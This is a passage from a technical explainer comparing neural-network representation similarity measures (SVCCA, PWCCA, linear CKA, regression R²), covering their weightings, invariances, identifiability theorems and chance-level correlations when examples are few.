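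Raghu and colleagues then used the directions to compress a network. Let W be the weight matrix that acts on a layer's output x, and let P be a matrix with k rows that projects x onto the k chosen directions. They replace

Wx with (WPᵀ)(Px),

so that only k numbers pass through the layer instead of its full width. In this way they reduced the final five hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network to 0.35 of their original size, one after another, with hardly any effect on accuracy.

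The saving in weights is smaller than you would expect from the figure of 0.35, because two matrices replace one. If W is 512 × 512 and k is 179, the two new matrices have 183,296 weights in total, which is 70% of the original 262,144.

For this successful compression, Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer with the same network's logits, the raw outputs for each class, which gave better results than comparing two networks. This makes sense for compression, since the layers have to produce the logits. But it makes the result little evidence of whether separately trained networks share their important directions. Ten logits also give only ten canonical correlations, so correlation with the logits can't have ranked most of the retained directions.

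### Directions that settle and directions that drift

SVCCA either keeps or drops each component, then gives equal weight to those it keeps. Morcos and colleagues objected to the equal weighting, citing evidence from how layers change during training.

They studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 text collections. They compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off, so the network had apparently reached its final performance before the directions with those correlations had settled.

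Morcos and colleagues also applied CCA to a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They took the 100 directions of the early layer with the highest correlations, which had already settled, and the 100 with the lowest. When they compared each group with the layer at other points in training, the settled group stayed highly correlated with it, while the unsettled group quickly became uncorrelated. Morcos and colleagues call the settled directions signal and say the unsettled ones likely represent noise.

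Part of the contrast comes from the selection, because Morcos and colleagues chose the unsettled group for scoring badly at the halfway point. The scores at other times are more informative, and they show that directions that are stable over one stretch of training tend to be stable over the rest. However, this experiment did not test whether removing the drifting directions hurts performance. A network could keep changing how it represents something useful while its accuracy stays level.

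The test also sorted directions by stability, whereas PWCCA weights them by size. Morcos and colleagues connect the two by hypothesizing that directions accounting for more of a layer's activations are likely to be more important to the layer.

They also considered averaging only the statistically significant canonical correlations, using Bartlett's test (1941) to estimate how many there are. They decided against it because the test has to check one cutoff after another, which takes a lot of computation. Significance also doesn't measure how important a direction is, since with enough examples even a very weak correlation along an unimportant direction becomes significant.

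### The PWCCA weights

Let h₁, h₂, … be the canonical variables of X, scaled to length one, and let x₁, x₂, … be the columns of X, one for each neuron. PWCCA gives the i-th canonical correlation the weight

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. Since hᵢ has length one, the inner product is the amount of neuron j's response that lies along hᵢ, and the sum adds these amounts over the layer, ignoring signs. The score is the weighted average

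PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

Numerical errors can leave the computed canonical variables not quite perpendicular, so Morcos and colleagues first correct them with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It subtracts from each vector any part that lies along the earlier ones, then rescales the remainder to length one. They usually report the distance, which is 1 minus the score.

In case A, the canonical variables of X are e₁ and e₂, and its neurons are 10e₁ and e₂. The weights are therefore 10 and 1, and the score is

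(10 · 1 + 1 · 0.6) / 11 = 0.964.

In case B, the weights are 1 and 10, which gives

(1 · 1 + 10 · 0.6) / 11 = 0.636.

PWCCA separates the two cases without a cutoff, and a small change in the activations does not make it jump as SVCCA does. Weak directions still have some influence. The weights grow with the standard deviation along a direction rather than with its variance, so in case A e₂ gets 9% of the weight although it holds only 1% of the variance.

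The tutorial reproduced on notebook.community applies several summaries to the second hidden layers of two separately trained MNIST networks. Each layer has 500 neurons, and the comparison uses 10,000 test images. The tutorial also applies the summaries to two tables of random numbers of the same size, as a baseline for unrelated layers.

| Summary | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
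| Mean CCA similarity | 0.407 | 0.191 |
| Mean of the 20 highest canonical correlations | 0.958 | 0.411 |
| SVCCA, 20 components per layer | 0.733 | 0.035 |
| PWCCA | 0.715 | 0.192 |

The same two layers score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.96, depending on how the correlations are summarized. The highest score comes from keeping only the highest correlations, which also doubles the score of the random numbers. SVCCA selects directions by how strongly a layer varies along them, while PWCCA uses this to weight them, and the two methods give nearly the same score here. The tutorial still calls both methods heuristics. It warns that low-variance directions may not be noise in some networks, such as those with saturating nonlinearities, which squeeze large inputs into a narrow range of outputs.

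### The planted-signal test

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial layers, where they knew what was shared. Each layer had 200 neurons with responses to 2,000 data points. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried signal drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the rest carried weaker random noise. For the second layer, they applied a random rotation to the signal neurons and added fresh noise, so the two layers shared all of their signal and nothing else.

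As the share of signal neurons fell, mean CCA similarity increasingly underestimated the shared structure. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was between the two.

The 99% rule would explain SVCCA's middle position. Morcos and colleagues write the noise distribution as N(0, 0.1), where 0.1 could be the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the standard deviation, each noise neuron has one hundredth of a signal neuron's variance. With 100 signal neurons, the signal accounts for just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA can discard all the noise. With 20 signal neurons, the signal accounts for about 92%, so SVCCA has to keep most noise directions to reach 99%.

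The design favours PWCCA because the noise has low variance, and PWCCA gives low-variance directions less weight. If 100 signal neurons and 100 noise neurons had the same variance, the weights would be about equal and PWCCA would do no better than the plain mean. In the MNIST comparison, for example, the random numbers vary equally in all directions and score 0.192 with PWCCA and 0.191 with the plain mean. If the noise were stronger than the signal, PWCCA would do worse than the plain mean, as it does in case B if we count the larger pattern as noise.

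Morcos and colleagues defend the weak noise in the planted-signal test as typical of real networks, citing research on network compression in which removing small weights does little harm. But a small weight on one connection is different from a low-variance direction in a layer's activations. The projection test by Raghu and colleagues is more relevant, though they ranked directions with SVCCA and not by variance alone. The planted-signal test shows that PWCCA works if noise is weak, but not whether the weak directions of a trained network are noise.

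When Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on true and on random labels, they applied a threshold to remove low-variance noise in addition to using PWCCA's weights.

### From PWCCA to linear regression

Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in PWCCA turns the score into the R² of a linear regression that predicts X from Y. This R² is the share of X's variance that weighted sums of Y's neurons can explain.

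To see this, assume that X is no wider than Y, so that the canonical variables of X span its whole subspace. Each neuron of X is then a sum of parts along them:

xⱼ = Σᵢ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ hᵢ.

Regression on Y replaces each hᵢ by its projection onto the subspace of Y. Because hᵢ correlates only with its own partner in Y, this projection is ρᵢ times that partner and has length ρᵢ. Different partners are perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up. The explained part of neuron j has squared length Σᵢ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩² ρᵢ², and the whole neuron has squared length Σᵢ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩². Write α′ᵢ for the sum of ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩² over all neurons j. Then

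R² = (α′₁ρ₁² + α′₂ρ₂² + …) / (α′₁ + α′₂ + …). ∎

This has the same form as PWCCA, with squares in place of absolute values. The squared weights are proportional to variance, so regression separates the two worked cases more sharply.

| Score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA similarity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| SVCCA, 99% of the sum of singular values | 0.8 | 0.8 |
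| PWCCA | 0.964 | 0.636 |
| R² for predicting X from Y | 0.994 | 0.366 |

If X is wider than Y, there are fewer canonical variables than directions in X, and PWCCA leaves out the part of X that lies outside them. Suppose X has the neurons 10e₁ and e₂, and Y has a single neuron, e₂. The only canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA is 1 whatever the weight. Yet Y explains only 1/101 of the variance in X (R² ≈ 0.01). So when the layers differ in width, a high PWCCA score does not show that one layer accounts for most of the other.

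### Which invariances survive

Mean CCA similarity is the same after any invertible linear map of either layer. SVCCA and PWCCA are designed to depend on variance, and stretching a direction changes its variance, so they must each lose some of this invariance, though they lose it in different ways.

As Kornblith and colleagues point out, SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. A rotation of the neurons never changes this subspace, because it preserves the singular values and the components' response patterns. A stretch can change it, and the stretch that turns case A into case B lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6 under the variance rule.

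Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this in trained networks. Batch normalization layers shift and rescale each neuron separately, so plain CCA cannot distinguish their output from their input. The SVCCA similarity was slightly less than perfect, because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

The PWCCA score depends on the neurons of Y only through the canonical correlations and the canonical variables. If no correlations are tied, an invertible map of Y changes neither, so the score stays the same. The weights also depend directly on the neurons of X, so an invertible map of X can change the score, even if the map is only a rotation.

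Take a layer X with three neurons that equal its three canonical variables, h₁, h₂ and h₃, with correlations 1, 1 and 0. All the weights are 1, and the score is 2/3 = 0.667. Now rotate the first two neurons by 45 degrees, so that they become (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The variance along every direction is the same as before. But h₁ now has an inner product of size 1/√2 with each of two neurons, so its weight is 2/√2 = 1.414, and the same goes for h₂. The score becomes

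(1.414 + 1.414) / (1.414 + 1.414 + 1) = 0.739.

The absolute values cause this because they give a direction more weight when it is spread over many neurons than when it is confined to one. In a layer of 512 neurons, the weight of a direction with a fixed variance can differ by a factor of up to √512, or about 23, depending on how evenly it is spread. Squared inner products would avoid the problem, since their sum doesn't change under rotation.

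Two of the example's correlations are also tied at 1. Tied directions are not unique, as Björck and Golub noted for principal angles, so a program could return either the original pair or the rotated pair as the canonical variables, giving a score of 0.667 or 0.739 for the same two layers. The score depends on rotation even without a tie. With correlations of 1, 0.9 and 0, the canonical variables are fixed up to sign, and the same rotation changes the score from 0.633 to 0.702.

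| Change | SVCCA | PWCCA, if applied to X | PWCCA, if applied to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Multiplying the whole layer by a constant | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Rotating the neurons | Same score | Score can change | Same score |
| Any other invertible linear map | Same score if the retained subspace is unchanged | Score can change | Same score |

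(The entries for PWCCA assume that no correlations are tied.)

PWCCA also depends on which layer comes first, because only one layer supplies the weights. Let X be the first layer of case A, with neurons 10e₁ and e₂, and let Y be the second layer of case B, with neurons e₁ and 6e₂ + 8e₃. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6 in either order. The score is 0.964 with weights from X but 0.636 with weights from Y, because the perfectly matched pattern accounts for most of the variance in X and little of it in Y. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this asymmetry keeps their measure from being a true distance.

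The asymmetry could be useful for measuring how much of one layer has a counterpart in another. It is awkward in a grid of similarities between many layers, and later users have removed it. Kornblith and colleagues add the scores from the two orders when they search for matching layers. An R package described in RDocumentation's *pwcca* also returns a symmetric table of scores. Averaging the two orders in the example gives 0.8, so a published PWCCA value for these layers could be 0.964, 0.636 or 0.8, depending on the convention.

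## What is lost by ignoring every invertible linear map

SVCCA and PWCCA each give up part of CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues count this invariance among CCA's advantages, while Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not have it at all. The disagreement does not depend on sample size, so assume for now that data are unlimited and that unrelated directions have a correlation of exactly 0. (Layers with more neurons than there are examples cause a separate problem for every score with this invariance.)

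### The next layer can undo the map

Suppose the next layer computes φ(XW + b), where W holds its weights, b its constant offsets and φ its nonlinearity. Anyone who replaces X with XS, for an invertible matrix S, can also replace W with S⁻¹W. Since

(XS)(S⁻¹W) = XW,

every later activation stays the same, and so does the network's output. In the earlier small example, C was half the sum of neurons A and B, and D was half their difference. A neuron in the next layer that computes 3A + B can compute 4C + 2D instead. If the two versions of the layer serve the rest of the network equally well, it seems reasonable to call them the same. Raghu and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that the invariance allows comparisons between layers with no natural alignment, such as layers from different architectures.

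The argument shows that the next layer could use the mixed activations, but not that the layer itself could produce them. For instance, many networks set negative activations to zero, so their layers can't produce most mixtures of neurons, which contain negative values. The argument is even weaker for flattened convolutional layers, where CCA also ignores arbitrary mixing between positions in the image. A convolution in the next layer generally can't undo that mixing, because it applies the same small filter everywhere.

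### When outputs determine a layer up to a linear map

A stronger argument applies to the last hidden layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under conditions that many models meet, two models with identical output probabilities have last hidden layers that differ only by an invertible linear map.

The theorem covers models that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

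p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Here f(x) is the list of M activations in the last hidden layer, and g(y) is the list of M weights that the output layer uses for label y. Most classifiers have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose "label" is the next token of text.

Let f̃ and g̃ belong to another model that gives the same probabilities. For any two labels a and b, the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) is the same in both models. The denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

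(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g̃(a) − g̃(b))·f̃(x).

Now choose M pairs of labels, and make the M differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for g̃ to get L̃. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f̃(x) = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input, so one linear map turns one model's layer into the other's. ∎

Conversely, applying any invertible matrix S to f and (Sᵀ)⁻¹ to g leaves every probability unchanged, so the outputs cannot be used to tell which of these versions a network has learned. Mean CCA similarity is 1 between any two of them, whereas a score that depends on variance can be lower.

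Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L̃ be invertible the diversity condition. With a fixed set of K classes, the condition can hold only if K is at least M + 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and a layer width of around a thousand, so it has plenty of labels. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, so the theorem applies only if its last hidden layer has nine neurons or fewer. Most of the networks in the SVCCA and PWCCA papers were far wider than that. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, which are the ones people most often compare.

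Roeder and colleagues tested whether trained networks come close to the theorem's limit. In a simulation with 18 classes and a layer of two neurons, where an exact fit was possible, mean CCA similarity between two networks rose to its maximum during training. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to recognize which lower image patch belongs with a given upper patch. Linear similarity between these networks increased with training time, amount of data and number of hidden units (64 to 8,192).

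They then compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA with between 16 and 768 components. The last hidden layers were much more correlated across models than three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it strictly, because the four models have different widths and don't give identical probabilities.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

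No two separately trained networks have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply that the representations are nearly linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this implication can fail. They measure the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the difference in log probability over labels, weighted by the probability one of the models gives each label.

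Their construction is easiest to picture with a last hidden layer of two neurons. In one model, inputs with the same label form a cluster, and the clusters lie in different directions around a circle, each close to its label's weight vector. The other model has the same clusters in a different order, with the weight vectors moved to match. An invertible linear map of the plane can reverse the order of directions around a circle but can't shuffle it, so no such map relates the two layers. As the weight vectors grow longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so their outputs converge while the hidden layers don't change. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but mean CCA similarity never rose above 0.001.

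The gap arises because the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the ratios between the probabilities of all labels, including pairs that are both extremely unlikely for a given input, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives such labels almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how the differences between the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and labels. They prove that a small enough distance guarantees similar representations, but their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the guarantee to apply.

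Those models did show similar shuffling. Two networks with a two-neuron last hidden layer had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but in one the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" and in the other between "automobile" and "horse". Their mean CCA similarity was 0.55. The networks performed equally well, but their outputs were not nearly equal, since the divergence between the models was about 1.1. A two-neuron layer is also an extreme case. On synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that widening the other layers brought both the outputs and the representations closer together.

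Two networks can therefore have almost identical outputs even when the CCA score between their last hidden layers is low. Exact identifiability still supports the invariance, because outputs alone can't distinguish a layer from its linear transformations. But one might want a similarity score to reflect more than outputs.

### What a stretch changes

Kornblith and colleagues point out that although the next layer can undo a stretch, training it on the stretched activations would go differently. Suppose a linear neuron learns by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with step size η. The error in its weights along each principal component of its input then shrinks at every step by a factor of

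1 − η × (variance of that component).

In case A of the four-input example, layer X has variance 25 along the pattern e₁ and 0.25 along e₂. With η = 0.02, each training step multiplies the error by 0.5 along e₁ and by 0.995 along e₂. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error remains along e₁ and 95% along e₂. In case B the variances are swapped, so the neuron learns to use e₂ first. If training stops early, the neuron learns different functions from the two versions of the layer. Rotating the layer would make no difference, because it leaves the variances unchanged.

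Kornblith and colleagues cite similar results for very wide nonlinear networks, and take the popularity of batch normalization as further evidence that scale matters to training. They conclude that a score should be invariant to rotating the layer or multiplying all of it by a constant, but not to stretching some directions more than others. The argument about rotations holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam, a widely used alternative, adapts its step size for each weight separately, so even a rotation can change the course of training.

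Kornblith and colleagues found that scale does not vary randomly between networks, so it can be a useful basis for comparison. When they plotted CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of a layer in two separately trained networks, the images fell into similar arrangements. Scale also distinguished types of layer in Transformer translation models. CKA showed an alternating pattern between attention and feed-forward sublayers after an operation that rescales each channel. CCA could not show this pattern, because it ignores invertible linear maps, including the rescaling of channels.

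A stretch also changes which examples are close together. In case A, input 1 is at distance 1 from input 2 and distance 10 from input 3 in the activations of X. In case B these distances are 10 and 1, so input 1's nearest neighbour is now input 3. CCA treats the two versions of X as identical, even though distances between activations are useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another.

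### One set of overlaps, two weightings

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Kornblith and colleagues propose instead, starts from similarities between examples. The matrix XXᵀ has n rows and n columns and holds the inner product of every pair of rows in X. YYᵀ does the same for Y. Linear CKA treats these two tables as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. This simplifies to

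CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a layer's neurons preserves all its inner products between examples, so CKA doesn't change. Stretching alters them.

To compare CKA with CCA, let uᵢ be the response pattern of the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be its squared singular value, which is n times its variance. Write u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ for the same quantities in Y. The uᵢ form an orthonormal basis for the subspace of X, so the earlier formula for mean squared CCA similarity gives

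mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / p.

Since XXᵀ is the sum of the matrices λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²) ).

Mean squared CCA and linear CKA both add up the same squared overlaps between the principal components of the two layers. CCA weights every overlap equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances. If the layers have equal width, whitening them first makes linear CKA equal to mean squared CCA.

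In the four-input example, only two overlaps are not zero.

| Pair of components | Squared overlap | Weight in CCA, both cases | Weight in CKA, case A | Weight in CKA, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| e₂ and 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃ | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| **Score** | | **0.68** | **0.9999** | **0.360** |

CKA separates the cases more sharply than PWCCA (0.964 and 0.636) and slightly more sharply than regression (0.994 and 0.366). CKA's weights multiply the variances of both layers, so a tenfold difference in standard deviation becomes a ten-thousandfold difference in weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this on neural data by perturbing one principal component at a time and finding that the effect on CKA grew with the square of the component's variance.

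Weighting all directions equally can mislead in two ways. Suppose each layer has 200 neurons, with 10 strong directions and 190 weak ones. The strong directions have ten times the standard deviation of the weak ones and together hold 84% of the variance. In one pair of layers, the strong directions agree exactly and the weak ones are unrelated. In another pair, the reverse is true.

| Score | Agreement only in the 10 strong directions | Agreement only in the 190 weak directions |
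|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| PWCCA | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| R² of linear regression | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.002 |

(The PWCCA figures assume that each canonical variable coincides with one neuron.)

CCA counts weak directions as much as strong ones, even though the weak ones hold little of the variance. Disagreement in the weak directions therefore hides agreement in the strong ones, and agreement in the weak directions counts fully. PWCCA reduces the problem but still ranks the two pairs in the same order as CCA, because there are so many weak directions. SVCCA with a 99% threshold hardly helps, since it would keep 179 of them. Real networks may resemble the first column. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained CIFAR-10 networks shared mainly their largest components, and that the shared part of a 64-neuron layer had only about ten dimensions.

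### Small directions that matter

Whether CKA's results are better depends on whether a direction's variance reflects its importance. It may not, because the next layer can multiply a small signal by a large weight. Suppose that in case A a neuron in the next layer weights the first neuron by 1 and the second by 100. It computes 10e₁ + 100e₂ from X and 10e₁ + 60e₂ + 80e₃ from Y. The two responses have a correlation of only 0.60, although the CKA between X and Y is 0.9999.

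Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a similar blind spot in CKA when they tested it on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted varying numbers of the smallest principal components from BERT's representations and measured how accurately a simple classifier could still identify a sentence's sentiment. PWCCA tracked the losses in accuracy best. CKA did much worse because deleting small components barely changed its score, even though some of them evidently carried usable information. But any score that fell as more components were deleted would probably do well in this test, so the result is stronger evidence against CKA than for PWCCA's particular weights.

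Variance can also be large for uninteresting reasons. According to *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), a few inputs with unusually large activations can dominate a layer's first principal component. As that component's share of the variance approaches 100%, CKA approaches the squared overlap ⟨u₁, u′₁⟩². A handful of images can then determine the measured similarity of two layers, regardless of how the layers represent the rest of the dataset.

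### What a linear readout can recover

The dispute over weighting becomes more concrete if we ask what someone could predict from each layer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, imagine a readout, a weighted sum Xw that tries to reproduce some target z with one value per input. They choose the weights to

maximize zᵀXw/n − ½ wᵀGw,

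where the matrix G sets the penalty. They fit a readout of Y to the same target and take the inner product of the two readouts. Averaging this over random targets and normalizing gives a similarity score, which depends on G.

If G is the layer's covariance matrix, the penalty depends on the variance of the readout, regardless of how large the weights are. The best readout is then the ordinary least-squares prediction of z, the projection of z onto the layer's subspace. For layers of equal width, the score is mean squared CCA similarity. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty depends on the size of the weights, and the score is linear CKA.

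In case A, reproducing e₁ from the neuron 10e₁ takes a weight of 0.1, while reproducing e₂ takes a weight of 1. The two are equally easy to use under the penalty on readout variance, but the readout favours e₁ under the penalty on weights. So CCA reflects what a linear readout could extract with weights of any size, and CKA reflects what it extracts when large weights are penalised. Noise in the activations would also make weak directions harder to use, since a large weight amplifies the noise along with the signal.

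Neither score reflects the tasks a network was trained for. The random targets in this result are uncorrelated across inputs, so two photographs of the same truck are no more likely to share a target value than a truck and a frog. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing a set of relevant targets instead, or looking at the target on which two layers agree most or least. Such a score could ignore a large difference that doesn't matter to the task, or detect a small one that does.

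One could also drop the restriction to linear readouts. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar, in the strict sense, if they contain the same information about the input. This definition ignores every invertible map, including nonlinear ones. Any two layers that give each input distinct activations would count as equivalent to each other and to the raw pixels. Kornblith and colleagues had already rejected mutual information as a similarity score for a related reason. CCA is therefore a compromise that ignores differences a linear readout can undo, but not those that would take further nonlinear layers to undo.

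### A dial between CCA and CKA

The canonical ridge, the usual remedy for nearly singular layers, also connects the two scores. If κ is the constant added to the diagonals of XᵀX and YᵀY, the weight of each squared overlap becomes

λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) × λ′ⱼ/(λ′ⱼ + κ).

At κ = 0 every weight is 1, as in CCA. When κ is much larger than every λ, the weights are nearly proportional to λᵢλ′ⱼ, as in CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for layers of equal width and with CKA's normalization, the score moves from mean squared CCA to linear CKA as κ grows. If a large constant is added to only one of the two layers, the score, suitably normalized, approaches that of linear regression instead.

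| κ | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.366 |
| Unlimited (linear CKA) | 0.9999 | 0.360 |

Williams and colleagues propose a different adjustable measure, which can whiten each layer only partly. Full whitening gives mean CCA similarity. Without whitening, the method rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle between them. The cosine of this angle is 0.996 in case A and 0.604 in case B. These values are less extreme than CKA's because the weights grow with variance rather than with its square.

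One can choose κ by how well the matched directions predict new data, but Kornblith and colleagues object that the result would depend on sample size and that good prediction is not the same as similarity. κ has a clearer meaning in the readout interpretation, where it sets how heavily large weights are penalized relative to a large readout. The right value therefore depends on how easily whatever reads the layer can amplify a weak signal.

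## What happens when there are too few examples

The arguments for and against CCA's invariance assumed unlimited data. The invariance causes another problem when the number of examples, n, is small relative to the number of neurons. CCA searches every weighted sum of neurons in both layers, so with few examples it finds strong correlations even between unrelated layers.

### Layers as wide as the dataset

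In the extreme case, a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with CCA's invariance gives the same result for all such layers.

Theorem 1. Let X and Y be matrices with n rows and p columns, both of rank n. Let s be a similarity score that stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to the first layer, so that s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible A and every layer Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

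The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its columns span. It can't exceed the number of columns, so a rank of n requires at least n neurons.

To prove the theorem, take the n rows of X, which are independent lists of p numbers. Choose p − n more rows that are independent of each other and perpendicular to the rows of X, and stack them underneath. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′. Build Y′ from Y in the same way, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so

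s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). ∎

A trained layer and a table of random numbers therefore get the same score if both have rank n.

With centering, the problem starts at n − 1 neurons instead of n. Once every column sums to zero, the last row is the negative of the sum of the other rows, so the rank is at most n − 1. For two centered layers of rank n − 1, the proof applies to the first n − 1 rows, and the last row then matches because the others determine it.

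When a layer's centered responses to n inputs have rank n − 1, CCA gives it a score of 1 with any other layer. All possible centered responses to n inputs form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so this layer spans the whole space, including the other layer's subspace. Every canonical correlation is therefore 1, even if the other layer is narrow. PWCCA is also 1 because it is a weighted average of these correlations. The matched directions mean little either. According to *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016), infinitely many pairs of weight vectors reach a correlation of 1 when there are fewer examples than variables in the larger set.

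Convolutional layers easily become this wide if each channel at each position counts as a neuron. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained starts with 96 channels on a 32 × 32 grid. That makes 98,304 neurons, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that computing a score could require more examples than training the network.

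### Forced correlations

Narrower layers can also have perfect correlations that reveal nothing about them. If two subspaces have dimensions p₁ and p₂, together they span p₁ + p₂ dimensions minus the dimension of their overlap. This total can't exceed n − 1, so the overlap has at least

p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1)

dimensions, and each of them gives a canonical correlation of 1.

In the four-input example, the minimum number of perfect correlations is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the perfect correlation there was forced. For two layers of 512 neurons, at least 25 correlations equal 1 with 1,000 examples. With 600 examples, at least 425 of the 512 correlations equal 1, so mean CCA similarity is at least 0.83 whatever the layers compute.

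*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) gives the same count for data without centering, and points out that the forced correlations carry no information about the true ones.

### The score of two unrelated layers

For the two 512-neuron layers, the forced correlations disappear at 1,025 examples, but unrelated layers still score far above 0. With mean squared CCA similarity, their expected score has a simple formula.

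Let X be the narrower layer, with p₁ neurons, and let Y have p₂ neurons whose activations are Gaussian and independent of X. The subspace of Y is then equally likely to have any orientation within the n − 1 available dimensions. Take a vector q of length one from an orthonormal basis of X, and project it onto the subspace of Y. No dimension is special, so on average each of Y's p₂ dimensions captures 1/(n − 1) of the squared length of q. The expected squared length of the projection is therefore p₂/(n − 1). Mean squared CCA similarity is the average of these squared lengths over the basis vectors of X, which gives

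chance level = p₂/(n − 1),

as long as p₂ is at most n − 1. Only the width of the wider layer matters.

The individual correlations spread out around this average. If the widths stay fixed while n grows, the squared correlations shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/n, as *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) notes. If the widths grow in proportion to n, the distribution of the correlations approaches a fixed limit. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) credits the first result of this kind to Wachter in 1980. It also extends the result to non-Gaussian data, provided the entries are independent and don't have too many extreme values.

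Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, state that the highest chance correlation converges to the upper end of this distribution,

√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)),

where c₁ = p₁/(n − 1) and c₂ = p₂/(n − 1). If both ratios equal c, this simplifies to 2√(c(1 − c)). With about ten examples per neuron, c = 0.1 and the highest correlation between two unrelated layers is 2√0.09 = 0.6.

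The table gives the chance levels for two layers of 512 neurons. The last two columns come from the large-sample distribution.

| Examples | Mean squared CCA similarity | Mean CCA similarity | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 5,121 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 10,241 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 51,201 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

For tables the size of the random-number tables in the MNIST tutorial, these formulas predict a mean correlation of 0.191, the same as the tutorial reported. They predict a highest correlation of 0.44, slightly above the tutorial's average of 0.411 for the top 20.

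The planted-signal test by Morcos and colleagues had only 2,000 data points. By the same formulas, with 20 signal neurons, the 180 noise directions would still correlate at about 0.26 on average. Mean CCA similarity would then be about 0.33, although only a tenth of the directions were shared. With more data, the plain mean would have looked even worse.

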